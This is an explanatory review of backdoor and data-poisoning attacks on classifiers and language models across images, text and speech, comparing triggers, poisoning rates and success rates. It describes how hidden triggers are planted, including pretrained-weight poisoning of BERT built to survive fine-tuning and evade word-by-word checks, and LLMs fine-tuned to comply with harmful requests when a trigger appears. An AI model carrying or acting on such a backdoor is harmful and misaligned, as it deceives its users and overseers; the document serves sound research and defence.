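*Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) reports much stronger attacks, in which the attacker chooses which examples to poison instead of picking them at random. With a trigger based on writing style, the ASR was close to 100% on IMDB at 1% or 2% poisoning. On HateSpeech, a dataset of offensive posts, it rose from zero at 0.5% poisoning to only about 60% at 10%. Clean accuracy stayed near 90% throughout. Clean-label attacks on text are evidently stronger than the 2023 results suggested, but how much stronger still depends on the dataset.

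### Triggers that move after training

In the experiments above, the trigger stayed in the same place for training and testing. A real attacker may not be able to control the trigger's position, and some defences shift or distort the input to disrupt triggers that rely on a fixed position. A dynamic backdoor responds to triggers that vary in position or pattern. An earlier dynamic attack on images needed to poison about 30% of the training data, and Koffas, Picek and Conti (2022) looked for a way to poison less of it in *Dynamic Backdoors with Global Average Pooling*.

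Their idea relies on global average pooling, a common layer in neural networks. Each filter in a CNN produces a map of how strongly its feature appears at each position. The pooling layer replaces the map with its average, so the later layers receive information about how much of the feature was present but not where. A trigger learned at the beginning of a recording might then also work at the end, without extra poisoning. They built each network with and without the layer, trained it with the same trigger pattern in one of three positions, and tested it with the pattern in each of the three. They repeated every experiment ten times.

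Adding pooling to make the backdoor respond to a trigger in any position worked best in speech. The trigger was a 7 kHz tone lasting 0.15 seconds. In a large CNN without pooling, the backdoor responded only when the tone was in the position used for training. With pooling, it responded in all three positions, for both the 10-word and the 30-word dataset. Adding pooling to a small CNN cut its parameters from 321,962 to 25,962. On 30 words, this smaller network couldn't learn the backdoor, even when the tone's position was fixed. On 10 words, pooling made the backdoor more reliable when the tone's position changed but less reliable when it was fixed.

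The text experiments used five words inserted into IMDB reviews as the trigger and tested three networks. One network kept only each filter's strongest response across the whole review, so it found the trigger in any position, with or without average pooling. In the other two, pooling made the trigger's position almost irrelevant but kept the ASR at or below 65%. The ASR rose to 85% only when training continued after performance on held-out data began to worsen, which a careful developer would avoid. One of these networks comes from the same public TensorFlow tutorial as the simple text model that stayed below 80% in the 2023 study, so the two low results for text aren't independent.

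Pooling gave almost no benefit on images. With 100 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and an 8×8 square, the ASR was at least 90% when the square stayed in place. In three of the cases where the square moved, pooling raised the ASR to about 33%, and poisoning many more images hardly raised it further. Koffas and colleagues suggest that the earlier layers of deep CNNs have already discarded information about position. This explanation is puzzling, because a network without that information should respond to the square wherever it is.

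They conclude that such backdoors are possible but very rare. The network needs enough capacity to learn the trigger from a few examples, but it must not generalise so well that it ignores those examples. The attacker controls only some of the data in this scenario, so can't choose a suitable network. Later attacks train specifically for variable triggers. The one in *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026), on models that describe images in words, succeeded at high rates even with triggers that had not appeared in training. This result shows that a backdoor can generalise to new triggers, but not that ordinary poisoning would cause this by accident.

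### Attack results from two detection papers

Researchers who test backdoor detectors on several modalities need working backdoors in each, so their attack results can also be compared across modalities. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, trained a classifier to distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. To evaluate it, they produced 256 backdoored models for each combination of dataset and attack, using versions of BadNets and Blend. In recordings, the BadNets trigger overwrote a stretch of sound instead of a patch of pixels.

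The BadNets triggers were squares of 2×2 to 5×5 pixels for images, sounds of 0.05 to 0.2 seconds for speech, and phrases of one or two words for text. Each model had a random trigger size, position, pattern and target class, and a random poisoning rate between 5% and 50%. The Blend triggers had a strength between 5% and 20%. Blending doesn't apply to words, so text has only a BadNets result.

| Data | Clean accuracy without a backdoor (%) | ASR, BadNets version (%) | ASR, Blend version (%) |
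|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.47 | 99.76 | 99.68 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 61.34 | 99.65 | 89.92 |
| Speech Commands, 10 words | 83.43 | 98.66 | 98.82 |
| Film reviews, 2 classes | 74.69 | 97.47 | not applicable |

The BadNets version succeeds most often on the two image datasets, less often on speech and least often on text. Correcting for chance widens the gap between images and text, because the clean review model is already wrong about 25% of the time. The corrected success rate is 96.6% for text and 99.6% for CIFAR-10.

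The Blend results add a comparison missing from BackdoorMBTI, which tested Blend on speech but not on images. Blend scores 8.9 points higher on speech than on CIFAR-10 but 0.9 points lower than on MNIST, so whether it is stronger on speech depends on the image dataset. Even at equal blending strengths, the triggers may not be equally strong, because Xu and colleagues drew the trigger's pixel values from the range 0 to 1 but its sound values from 0 to 0.2.

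Gao and colleagues got similarly high rates. Their image patches had an ASR of 100% in all four combinations of two datasets and two ResNets. Seven words inserted into IMDB reviews also reached 100%, and ten words in consumer complaints reached 99.54% with an LSTM and 99.94% with a CNN. Random noise added to speech reached 98.36% and 99.43% with two CNNs. But we can't use these figures to rank the modalities, because Gao and colleagues made sure that every attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. They also poisoned a larger share of the text and speech data than of the image data, though the text and speech attacks did no better. The share was about 1.2% for CIFAR-10, 2.4% for IMDB and 3% for the complaints. For speech, they describe 1,000 poisoned recordings out of 20,827, but only 11,360 of the 20,827 were for training, so the rate was probably closer to 9%.

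### What the comparisons leave uncontrolled

Koffas and colleagues' design is strong within one modality. They kept the dataset and model the same and changed one trigger property at a time, so a higher ASR with a longer tone is good evidence that length matters for that model. Between modalities, they kept only the attack procedure and the approximate range of poisoning rates the same.

The image and text triggers hardly overlap in relative size. The smallest square in a CIFAR-10 photograph covers 16 of 1,024 pixels, and the longest text trigger takes up 4 of 250 words in a review, each 1.6% of the input. No text trigger in the study was as large, relative to its input, as the 8×8 square. The seven words that Gao and colleagues inserted took up 7% of a shortened 100-word review, and that attack succeeded 100% of the time, though with a different model and more poisoning. Larger triggers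 might therefore have improved the weak text results of 2023.

Matching these shares wouldn't make the triggers equally noticeable. A reader could easily miss "everyday" in a long review, but a 12×12 block of coloured noise in a small photograph is obvious. None of these experiments matched triggers by how noticeable they are to people.

Comparing IMDB, which has two classes, with AG News, which has four, can't isolate the effect of class count because the datasets also differ in text length, vocabulary and subject. Model and dataset can matter more than modality. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the Blend results for the two image datasets differ by 9.8 points, while the BadNets results for all three modalities are within 2.3 points of each other.

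The evidence also comes from few independent groups. Both studies led by Koffas grew out of a master's thesis, *Backdoor Attacks in Neural Networks* (Koffas, 2021), which had already found that trigger size nearly always matters and that the effect of position depends on the network. The two studies' agreement on these points is therefore weaker support than two separate replications would be. Koffas and colleagues call the 2023 findings "indications, not definitive conclusions".

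No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to fully replicate the 2023 experiments. Recent studies of code, speech emotion and clean-label text each vary the poisoning rate within one kind of data, and *DeBackdoor* covers only vision models, leaving text, speech and graphs to future work. Repeating the 2023 experiments with current pretrained text and speech models, and with smaller steps in the poisoning rate below 0.6%, would show whether text is harder to attack in general or the text model tested in 2023 was unusually resistant.

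## Studies of text models: from pixel patches to inserted words

Koffas and colleagues inserted up to four ordinary words into each text and found their models hard to attack. Researchers who study only text have tried many other triggers since 2019, including nonsense words, whole sentences and biblical prose, and most report success rates above 90%. They also tended to poison more of the training data than Koffas and colleagues did, which probably explains part of the difference.

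### Turning an image trigger into a text trigger

To adapt BadNets to text, an attacker must replace the patch with another small, fixed pattern that ordinary inputs almost never contain, usually a meaningless word such as "cf" or "bb". Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) used such words against BERT in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*. The attacker inserts the word at a random place in some negative reviews and relabels them as positive, just as with stamped images.

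In the BadNets formula, the mask m marks the pixels to overwrite. In a list of words, it would mark a position, and the attacker would replace the word there with the trigger. Most text versions of the attack insert the trigger instead, which keeps every original word but shifts the ones after it.

Image attacks that slightly change the whole picture, such as Blend and WaNet, have a looser counterpart in text attacks that rewrite the whole sentence in an unusual grammatical form or style, so that no single word reveals the trigger. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) describes one such attack, StyleBkd, which uses a language model to make sentences resemble the Bible or poetry and has a success rate above 90%.

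Some image attacks use a different pattern in each picture. *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021) describes a text counterpart in which a language model continues each text with a new sentence that fits the context, and that sentence is the trigger.

The table applies the main kinds of trigger to one sentence from a film review.

| Trigger in an image | Counterpart in text | Sentence |
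|---|---|---|
| None | None | Manages to be original, even though it rips off many of its ideas. |
| Small fixed patch | Rare word | Manages to be original, even though it rips off cf many of its ideas. |
| Larger fixed patch | Fixed sentence | I watched this 3D movie. Manages to be original, even though it rips off many of its ideas. |
| Slight change to the whole picture | Unusual grammar | Even though it rips off many of its ideas, it manages to be original. |
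| Slight change to the whole picture | Unusual style | Verily it is a new thing, though it hath taken many thoughts from others. |

The last two sentences were written by hand as illustrations. Real attacks use software to rewrite sentences, and the results are often clumsier. Of these triggers, only the rare word comes directly from an image attack. The others were designed for text and have a similar effect to image triggers but work differently.

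### Why a word can't be faint

The original sentence in the table comes from *BadNL* (2020), a study by Chen, Salem and colleagues of triggers made from characters, words and sentences. They point out that an attacker can add a small number to a pixel, but "movie" + 0.5 means nothing. An attacker can also hide a patch in the corner of a photograph, where it covers little of importance, but a sentence has no obvious equivalent. Adding even one letter can turn "not" into "knot", and the sentence may lose its negation.

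Their closest approach to Blend works on the embeddings of words. A language model first predicts a word that would fit at the chosen position. The attacker then averages its embedding, e₁, with that of a hidden trigger word, e₂:

e = λe₁ + (1 − λ)e₂

This has the same form as the Blend formula, with 1 − λ as the strength of the trigger. The averaged embedding rarely matches a real word's, so the attacker searches for the nearest real words. The attacker skips the two closest, which are always the two words that were averaged, and discards any with the wrong part of speech. With "first" as the hidden trigger, "ideas" in the example sentence became "notions", and the backdoored model rated the sentence strongly positive with 99.81% confidence.

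On IMDB reviews, λ = 0.25 gave an almost perfect success rate, but the substitute was so close to the hidden trigger that it lost the sense of the original word. At λ = 0.5, the attack succeeded 96.5% of the time at the start of a review and 95.3% at the end. At λ = 1, the hidden trigger contributed nothing and the rate fell to 50.3%, which is about what an ineffective trigger would score on a two-class task if the test set included reviews of the target class, as the study's formula allows. The attacker can adjust the strength of the trigger, but every setting still inserts a whole, readable word.

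Text can, however, carry a trigger that readers don't see. Some characters have zero width, and adding one to "ideas" leaves the word looking the same. The model's software no longer recognises the word and replaces it with a marker for unknown words, so the model receives a completely different token. This trigger, placed at the end of the text, had success rates of 99.9% on IMDB, 99.3% on Amazon reviews and 100% on SST-5, a five-class version of the film-review sentences. A program that strips such characters before training would remove the trigger.

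### Inserted sentences and the amount of poison

Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, inserted a fixed sentence into film reviews. Later researchers describe this as the first study devoted to text backdoors. Dai and Chen trained an LSTM on 10,000 IMDB reviews, half positive and half negative. Their shortest trigger was "I watched this 3D movie", and versions of 10 and 15 words added details about friends and a cinema. They put the trigger at random positions in 50 to 500 negative reviews, sometimes in the middle of another sentence, and relabelled those reviews as positive.

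| Poisoning rate | ASR, 5 words (%) | ASR, 10 words (%) | ASR, 15 words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 57.52 | 72.59 | 78.44 |
| 1% | 81.96 | 90.29 | 95.47 |
| 2% | 96.76 | 98.15 | 98.32 |
| 3% | 99.27 | 99.07 | 99.73 |

Each figure is the mean of five runs, tested on 300 triggered reviews. A clean model classified 84.5% of reviews correctly, and every backdoored model came within about one percentage point of that or better. If the clean model's errors were evenly split between the classes, the chance floor was about 15%, and the lowest success rate in the table corresponds to a corrected rate of only about 50%. The longer sentences raised success rates most when little of the training data was poisoned.

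These results may explain why text looked so resistant in the 2023 experiments. Koffas and colleagues used triggers of at most four words and poisoning rates of at most about 1%, just below the rate at which the success of Dai and Chen's shortest trigger rose from 82% to 97%. The networks were different, so this can't be the whole explanation, but a slightly higher poisoning rate might have changed the ranking of text and images.

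Later studies use several names for fixed-sentence attacks, including AddSent in BackdoorMBTI and InsertSent elsewhere. The origin is also unclear, since *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) credits AddSent to a 2017 paper by Jia and Liang, not to Dai and Chen. Its three test attacks are AddSent, a text version of BadNets and a syntax attack. It poisons 10% of the examples outside the target class, which is 5% of the whole dataset in a task with two classes of equal size.

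In *BadNL*, the attacker usually added a triggered copy of every training text, so half of the enlarged dataset carried the trigger. Chen, Salem and colleagues then tested how few triggered copies were enough, using BERT on SST-5. With a fixed misspelling, word or sentence as the trigger, copies equal to 2% of the original data gave an ASR of 100%. An ASR of at least 90% required 3% with invisible characters, 4% with a change of tense and 6% with the blended words.

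Less noticeable triggers thus needed up to three times as much poison, but visibility doesn't fully explain how much each trigger needed. The invisible character is the hardest to see, yet it needed less poison than the blended words, probably because it gives the model nearly the same signal every time, whereas the blended word changes from one text to the next.

### Triggers in grammar and style

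In *Hidden Killer*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2021) introduced the syntax attack that BackdoorMBTI calls SYNBKD. They used SCPN, a program that paraphrases a sentence to fit a given grammatical template. Their template put a subordinate clause first, then a comma and the main clause. For example, "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" became "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". They paraphrased a random sample of the training sentences, removed paraphrases that repeated words or that a language model scored as improbable, and gave the rest the target label.

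They compared this attack on SST-2 with attacks that use a rare word or a fixed sentence as the trigger. They attacked BERT and a BiLSTM, an LSTM that reads the sentence in both directions. In one condition, they trained the backdoored BERT further on clean data before testing it. In another, they applied ONION, a defence that deletes a word if the sentence becomes much more predictable without it.

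| Trigger | ASR, BiLSTM (%) | ASR, BERT (%) | ASR, BERT after clean training (%) | ASR, BERT with ONION (%) | Human detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 94.05 | 100 | 99.89 | 40.30 | 72.5 |
| Fixed sentence | 98.79 | 100 | 99.67 | 81.31 | 86.8 |
| Grammar | 93.08 | 98.18 | 91.53 | 98.02 | 9.9 |

The human detection score comes from annotators who looked for triggered sentences in a mixture of 40 triggered and 160 normal ones. This F1 score runs from 0 to 100 and falls when people miss triggered sentences or flag normal ones. The annotators found most of the inserted words and sentences but very few of the paraphrases. This is a little surprising because some paraphrases read oddly, such as "That the film is less than 90 minutes, it doesn't matter."

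Without a defence, the grammar trigger's success rate was one to eight points lower than the rare word's. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) likewise describes syntax and style triggers as stealthier but less effective than words. The difference depends on the dataset, however. On AG News, the grammar trigger beat the rare word against the BiLSTM (98.49% to 95.96%) and against BERT after clean training (99.52% to 94.18%). Qi and colleagues suspect that a model needs more examples to learn an abstract trigger. At the 20% poisoning rate they used for the BiLSTM, there were about 21,600 poisoned texts in AG News and only about 1,400 in SST-2.

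That rate, or 30% where BERT received clean training afterwards, is at least ten times the rate Dai and Chen needed with a fixed sentence as the trigger. Qi and colleagues chose it to make the ASR as high as possible while clean accuracy fell by less than two points. The word and sentence attacks had already reached their maximum ASR on BERT at that rate, so the comparison can't show how much more poison the grammar trigger needs.

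Both *BadNL* and *Hidden Killer* found that common patterns make weaker triggers. In *BadNL*, changing the trigger from a rare tense ("will have been managing") to the present perfect lowered the attack success rate by about 10% on IMDB, where 44% of reviews already contained the present perfect, but by only 0.5% on SST-5, where 5.3% of texts did. *Hidden Killer* tested six grammatical templates as triggers, and the success rate rose from 88.90% for the most common to 96.94% for the rarest.

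About 32% of the clean training sentences already had the structure of the most common template. If that structure alone activated the backdoor, the model with this template should have labelled nearly all such sentences positive, including the negative ones, and lost around 16 points of clean accuracy. But its clean accuracy was less than four points below that of the model with the rarest template. The backdoor probably depended partly on other traces of SCPN, the paraphrasing program, such as its choice of words, so a high success rate for "syntax" may partly reflect those traces.

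Experiments on text alone can show that an image attack works once it is rebuilt for text. A rare word can trigger a backdoor in BERT, as a patch of pixels can in an image classifier, and the model loses so little accuracy on clean inputs that the backdoor stays hidden in ordinary use. But none of these experiments included an image model trained under matching conditions, so they can't show that text is more vulnerable than images. Even among the text experiments, poisoning rates range from 0.5% to 50% of the dataset.

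### Backdoors in released weights

Many developers download a pre-trained language model and fine-tune it on their own data. An attacker can exploit this by planting a backdoor in the model before releasing it. The victim's data is clean, so the attack works only if the backdoor survives fine-tuning. Kurita, Michel and Neubig reported success rates of up to 100% for their method, RIPPLES, even without access to the victim's dataset.

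In *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, Li, Song and colleagues (2021) argued that such backdoors are fragile because ordinary poisoning puts most of the backdoor in BERT's upper layers, which fine-tuning changes much more than the lower ones. Their attack, LWP, measures the error at every layer during poisoned training, not just the last, so that the lower layers also learn the trigger.

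They also used pairs of words such as "cf" and "bb" as the trigger, and trained the model to ignore either word by itself. A defender who tests the vocabulary one word at a time would then miss the backdoor.

The tests used an unusually high learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. On SST-2, an unpoisoned model already gave the target label to 8.9% of triggered inputs from outside the target class. The rate was only 12.0% with the text version of BadNets, 18.0% with a simplified RIPPLES and 56.5% with LWP. Correcting for the 8.9% baseline leaves 3.4% for BadNets and 52% for LWP. When the attacker had only SST-2 sentences and the victim fine-tuned on the much longer IMDB reviews, LWP reached 15.0% with one trigger word and 55.7% with ten.

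These figures are far below the 100% reported for LWP in BackdoorMBTI, probably because the conditions there were much easier. They also conflict with *Hidden Killer*, where BadNets still had an ASR of 99.89% on SST-2 after clean training. The most likely reason for this conflict is the learning rate. Li and colleagues found all the attacks effective at 0.00002, but BadNets fell below 50% by 0.00007, and their main sentiment tests used 0.0001. The ASR of the same attack on the same dataset can therefore range from almost 100% to very low depending on how the victim trains the model.

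An attacker who controls training can also strengthen an existing trigger. In the dissertation *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, Lyu (2025) adds a term to the training objective that concentrates the model's attention on the trigger. Attention is how models such as BERT weigh the other tokens when they process each one. Lyu tested ten text attacks, and the added term raised their success rates at almost every poisoning rate, whether the labels were false or correct. Some attacks, including BadNets and AddSent, had success rates close to 100% in every setting.

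### How much poison large language models need

A large language model first trains on an enormous collection of text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker who had to poison a fixed percentage of that text would need to write an impractical amount. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether an attack requires a fixed percentage.

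The researchers trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as success.

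With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size, but 100 documents weren't enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Runs with half or double the usual amount of clean text gave similar results.

The pattern also held for two other behaviours. When Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, was trained further, the number of poisoned examples largely determined how well it learned to switch from English to German after the trigger. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. For Llama, the success rate changed little when the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

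These are simple behaviours, and the team did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage survive the later training that turns a model into a safe assistant. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the team had mixed in the poisoned data. The gibberish results measure a rise in perplexity rather than a classifier's ASR, so we can't use them to judge whether text is easier to attack than images.

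If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, studies that match only the poisoning rate don't give attackers equal resources against image and text models. A 10% rate means 5,000 images in CIFAR-10 but only 692 sentences in the version of SST-2 that Qi and colleagues used. However, Souly and colleagues tested only language models, and nobody has shown that a near-constant number of poisoned examples is enough for image or speech classifiers.

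### Triggers across languages

A multilingual model represents several languages with the same parameters, so a backdoor planted through one language might also work in others. Beniwal, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Char-mander Use mBackdoor!*, tested this with three models that rated the toxicity of sentences in English, Spanish, German, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. In the main experiment, they inserted "Google" into 1,000 neutral sentences in one language, labelled those sentences toxic, and then tested the word in all six languages.

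The averages below follow from their results for every pair of languages.

| Model | Mean ASR in the poisoned language (%) | Mean ASR in the other five (%) | Highest ASR in another language (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya | 76.3 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 92.2 | 15.0 | 92.8 |
| Gemma | 98.9 | 14.5 | 78.0 |

The backdoor sometimes transferred strongly between languages in Llama and Gemma, but hardly at all in Aya. One caption in the paper describes the cross-language effect as equal to the effect within one language, but these averages contradict that. Transfer also differed by direction. In Llama, poisoning Portuguese data gave an attack success rate of 92.8% in German, while poisoning German data gave only 8.6% in Portuguese. Between Hindi and the other languages, the rate never exceeded 2.2% in either direction.

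Beniwal and colleagues attribute the differences to model architecture and to the mix of languages in the original training data, but the three models differ in both, so the effects of these two causes can't be separated. They also used the same trigger string in every language, so the experiment shows whether a backdoor depends on the surrounding language, not whether a model recognises a translated trigger.

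The 1,000 sentences made up 4.2% of the training data but a quarter of the sentences in the poisoned language. In Aya and Llama, clean accuracy in that language fell by 8 to 23 points, enough for a developer who tested each language separately to notice.

The study also compared seven rare trigger words with six frequent ones, and the rare words had a slightly higher average ASR, 19.27% against 16.64%. Both averages include the poisoned language, which is why they are fairly high even for Aya. The two groups overlapped a great deal. The most successful of the thirteen words was a frequent one, the German "uhr" (clock), at 22.7%, and the least successful was a rare one, the Spanish "justicia" (justice), at 13.4%. Rarity helped much less here than in *BadNL* and *Hidden Killer*, and the choice of word mattered more than whether it was rare.

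## Studies of speech models: from pixel patches to tones and voice changes

Image triggers are easier to copy into sound than into text. A recording is a list of numbers that can rise or fall by any small amount, as pixels can, so BadNets and Blend have close equivalents in audio. Most of these triggers succeed more than 90% of the time when the model chooses from a fixed list of words or speakers. They work less well, or need a new design, when the system verifies people it wasn't trained on, transcribes whole sentences, or evens out the volume of its input.

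### Turning an image trigger into a sound

The usual counterpart of a patch is a short tone, click or burst of noise at one point in the recording. Xu and colleagues overwrote the speech at that point, but most attackers add the trigger to it:

x' = x + λt

Here x is the waveform, t is the trigger sound and λ sets the trigger's loudness. If the trigger lasts for the whole recording, this is the Blend formula, except that Blend also turns down the original. Researchers usually give the loudness in decibels. A trigger at 0 dB relative to the speech is as loud as the speech, while one at −45 dB has 10^(−45/20), or about 1/178, of the speech's amplitude.

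Image attacks that warp or restyle the whole picture correspond to speech attacks that change the pitch, timbre or emotion of a voice. In *Going In Style*, Koffas, Pajola and colleagues (2022) write such a trigger as S(x) instead of x + t, because the attacker transforms the recording without adding anything to it. The change is therefore different for every recording. A practical advantage of a fixed sound, as *FlowMur* (2023) points out, is that the attacker can use it in real time without knowing what the speaker will say.

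| Trigger in an image | Counterpart in sound | Can the attacker add it to live speech? |
|---|---|---|
| Small fixed patch | Short tone, click or noise | Yes, with a loudspeaker |
| Small fixed patch | Fixed block of values in the spectrogram | Generally not |
| Faint pattern over the whole picture | Quiet sound under the whole recording | Yes, with a loudspeaker |
| Warping or change of style | Different pitch, timbre or emotion | No, the attacker has to process a recording first |

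A spectrogram is a picture of sound, with time on one axis and frequency on the other, so an attacker can stamp a patch on it as on a photograph. Ye, Mao and colleagues (2023) did this in *Fake the Real* to compare with their own attack, placing a fixed pattern on the lowest ten frequencies. This is the most literal transfer of BadNets to speech, but it assumes that the attacker can edit the data on its way to the model.

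A loudspeaker can't reproduce most such patches. Stamping erases the speech energy in part of the spectrogram, but a sound played in a room can normally only add energy. The slices of a spectrogram also overlap. In several of the speech studies, each slice covers 25 milliseconds and starts 10 milliseconds after the last, so a sound in one slice also appears in its neighbours. Many patterns that are easy to draw on a spectrogram therefore match no real sound. A bright line at a single frequency is an exception because it is a steady tone.

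### Tones and everyday sounds

Before 2025, researchers mostly attacked small models that recognised single words or a fixed set of speakers. In *Can You Hear It?*, Koffas, Xu and colleagues (2022) used a 21 kHz tone, just above the range of human hearing, as the trigger. A digital recording can hold only frequencies below half its sampling rate, so they first converted the SpeechCommands recordings from 16,000 samples a second to 44,100. They attacked two CNNs and an LSTM that recognised either 10 or 30 words, and trained each model 15 times.

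With 200 poisoned recordings, a tone of only 20 milliseconds gave a nearly perfect attack success rate (ASR) on both CNNs. To make differences between triggers visible, Koffas and colleagues poisoned at most 80 recordings for the CNNs, or 0.59% of the 10-word data and 0.21% of the 30-word data. The ASR rose roughly in line with tone length. On the smaller CNN and the LSTM, a short tone worked better when cut into five pieces and spread over the recording. On the smaller CNN, a continuous tone worked worst in the middle of the clip, where it overlapped with the spoken word. Koffas and colleagues calculated the ASR over the whole test set, including the target word, which inflates the lower success rates.

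The experiment also made the trigger unusually easy to detect. The original recordings contained nothing above 8 kHz, and converting them to a higher sampling rate doesn't create high-frequency sound, so the 21 kHz tone was almost alone in the upper part of the spectrum. A system that samples audio at 16 kHz, the preferred rate for speech recognition, wouldn't capture the tone at all.

Other researchers hid the trigger among sounds that people expect to hear. Shi and colleagues (2022) used triggers shorter than a second that imitate birdsong and footsteps and work at any position in the audio. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes the attack's success on spoken commands and speaker recognition as high. DABA, also from 2022, uses everyday background noise as the trigger. Ye and colleagues call this an opportunistic attack because the backdoor can activate whenever the right noise happens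 to occur.

### Changes to the voice itself

Koffas and colleagues built their style triggers from digital guitar effects, such as distortion, chorus and a pitch shift of ten semitones. BackdoorMBTI includes this attack as GIS. They tested six styles on the 30 words of SpeechCommands, poisoned at most 1% of the training data and reached an attack success rate of up to 96%. Some styles exceeded 50% at a poisoning rate of 0.1% with false labels, but only two of the six worked with correct labels.

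The effects also made the speech harder to recognise. In a listening test, 30 people recognised 95% of the original words but between 45% and 89% of the processed ones, depending on the style. Models without a backdoor misclassified about 70% of the recordings in the two styles with a pitch shift. If those mistakes were spread evenly over the 29 wrong words, they would add only about 2.4 percentage points to the ASR. But a distorted word may well resemble one particular other word, and if that word were the target, the mistakes could add much more.

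Ye and colleagues used software to make 1% of the training recordings sound like a chosen speaker, and gave those recordings the target label. The attack success rate was 99.0% and 99.4% on two models that recognize spoken commands, and 100% and 99.9% on two that recognize speakers. Ten listeners noticed nothing abnormal about the converted recordings.

Other sentences converted to the same voice activated the backdoor 92% to 99.8% of the time, while conversions to different voices activated it at most 12% of the time. Genuine recordings of the chosen speaker never activated it, so the model must have relied on traces of the conversion software and not just on the voice. Similarly, the grammar trigger for text probably depended on traces of the paraphrasing program.

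In *EmoAttack* (2024), Yao, Xing and colleagues made triggers by converting neutral speech into angry, happy, sad or surprised speech. The angry and happy versions were the strongest triggers. The researchers compared the attack with six other attacks on four models for spoken commands and two for speaker recognition.

| Trigger | ASR on commands (%) | Poisoned recordings | ASR on speakers (%) | Poisoned recordings |
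|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on the spectrogram (BadNets) | 99.96 to 99.98 | 550 to 600 | 99.80 to 99.85 | 350 to 400 |
| Ultrasonic tone | 96.92 to 97.82 | 350 to 400 | 95.12 to 96.75 | 400 to 450 |
| Position-independent sound (Shi and colleagues) | 93.58 to 94.62 | 300 to 350 | 92.15 to 93.01 | 300 to 350 |
| Background noise (DABA) | 92.52 to 93.45 | 400 to 450 | 92.81 to 94.05 | 350 to 400 |
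| Raised pitch with a masking sound | 99.87 to 99.98 | 300 to 350 | 99.88 to 99.92 | 250 to 300 |
| Voice conversion | 99.78 to 99.98 | 250 to 300 | 99.91 to 99.93 | 250 to 300 |
| Emotion (EmoAttack) | 99.95 to 99.99 | 50 to 60 | 99.92 to 99.95 | 60 |

The emotion trigger needed by far the fewest poisoned recordings. Fifty recordings are about 0.05% of Speech Commands v2, the dataset for the word tests, which has about 105,000. However, Yao and colleagues used a different number of poisoned recordings for each attack. They say they chose settings that gave an ASR of 99%, but three of the attacks did not reach it, and we can't tell from the table whether more poisoned recordings would have helped.

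Two of those three, DABA and the attack by Shi and colleagues, may also have been at a disadvantage. *STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of backdoor detection, classes both among the attacks that need control over training, but the attacker in *EmoAttack* can change only the data. If Yao and colleagues tested versions that only poison data, those versions were weaker than the original designs. DABA's 91.85% in BackdoorMBTI may also come from a weaker version.

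Researchers have since made triggers from many other changes to speech. *GDBack* (2026) lists attacks that use rhythm, audio compression and small shifts in frequency, among others.

### Do image triggers suit speech?

*EmoAttack* says in its conclusion that it analyses how image and speech backdoors differ. The analysis is a short passage in the introduction, which argues that methods such as masking parts of a picture or adjusting its colours may not work for speech, because speech and images have different physical properties. Both papers it cites in support are about text.

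The success rates in the table above don't support this. The spectrogram patch reached 99.8% or more on all six models and beat three native audio attacks: the ultrasonic tone, the imitated everyday sounds and DABA. Ye and colleagues found the same on four models at 1% poisoning, where the spectrogram patch had an ASR between 99.84% and 100%. Its ASR was slightly higher than that of their own voice conversion attack on spoken commands, the same on one speaker model and slightly lower on the other.

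On spoken commands, the BadNets patch needed about ten times as many poisoned recordings as the emotion trigger. It also scored lower in a listening test by Yao and colleagues, in which ten people gave clean speech an average of 4.12 out of 5, emotional conversions 3.98 and BadNets recordings 3.67. Like the text studies, the two speech studies didn't train an image model for comparison, so they can't show that BadNets works better on speech than on images.

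### Speaker verification, where BadNets mostly fails

The speaker models above choose from a fixed list of people. A speaker verification system, such as one that unlocks a bank account by voice, decides whether a recording comes from one particular customer, who usually wasn't in the training data. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2020) found in *Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification* that the usual method of planting a backdoor doesn't work in this setting.

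Such a system works in three stages. During training, a network f learns to turn recordings into vectors, so that recordings of one speaker lie close together and those of different speakers lie far apart. A new customer then enrols with n recordings, and the system stores the average of their vectors:

v = (f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ)) / n

When someone later claims to be that customer, the system compares the new recording x with the stored average and accepts it if the similarity s(f(x), v) is above a threshold T.

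BadNets ties a trigger to a class in the training data, but the customer isn't one of those classes, and the attacker may know nothing about the customer's voice. Adding the same trigger to recordings of every training speaker, so that the model might match it with anyone, also works poorly because training pushes different speakers apart. The model either fails to learn the connection or learns it by moving all the speakers closer together, which ruins its ability to tell them apart.

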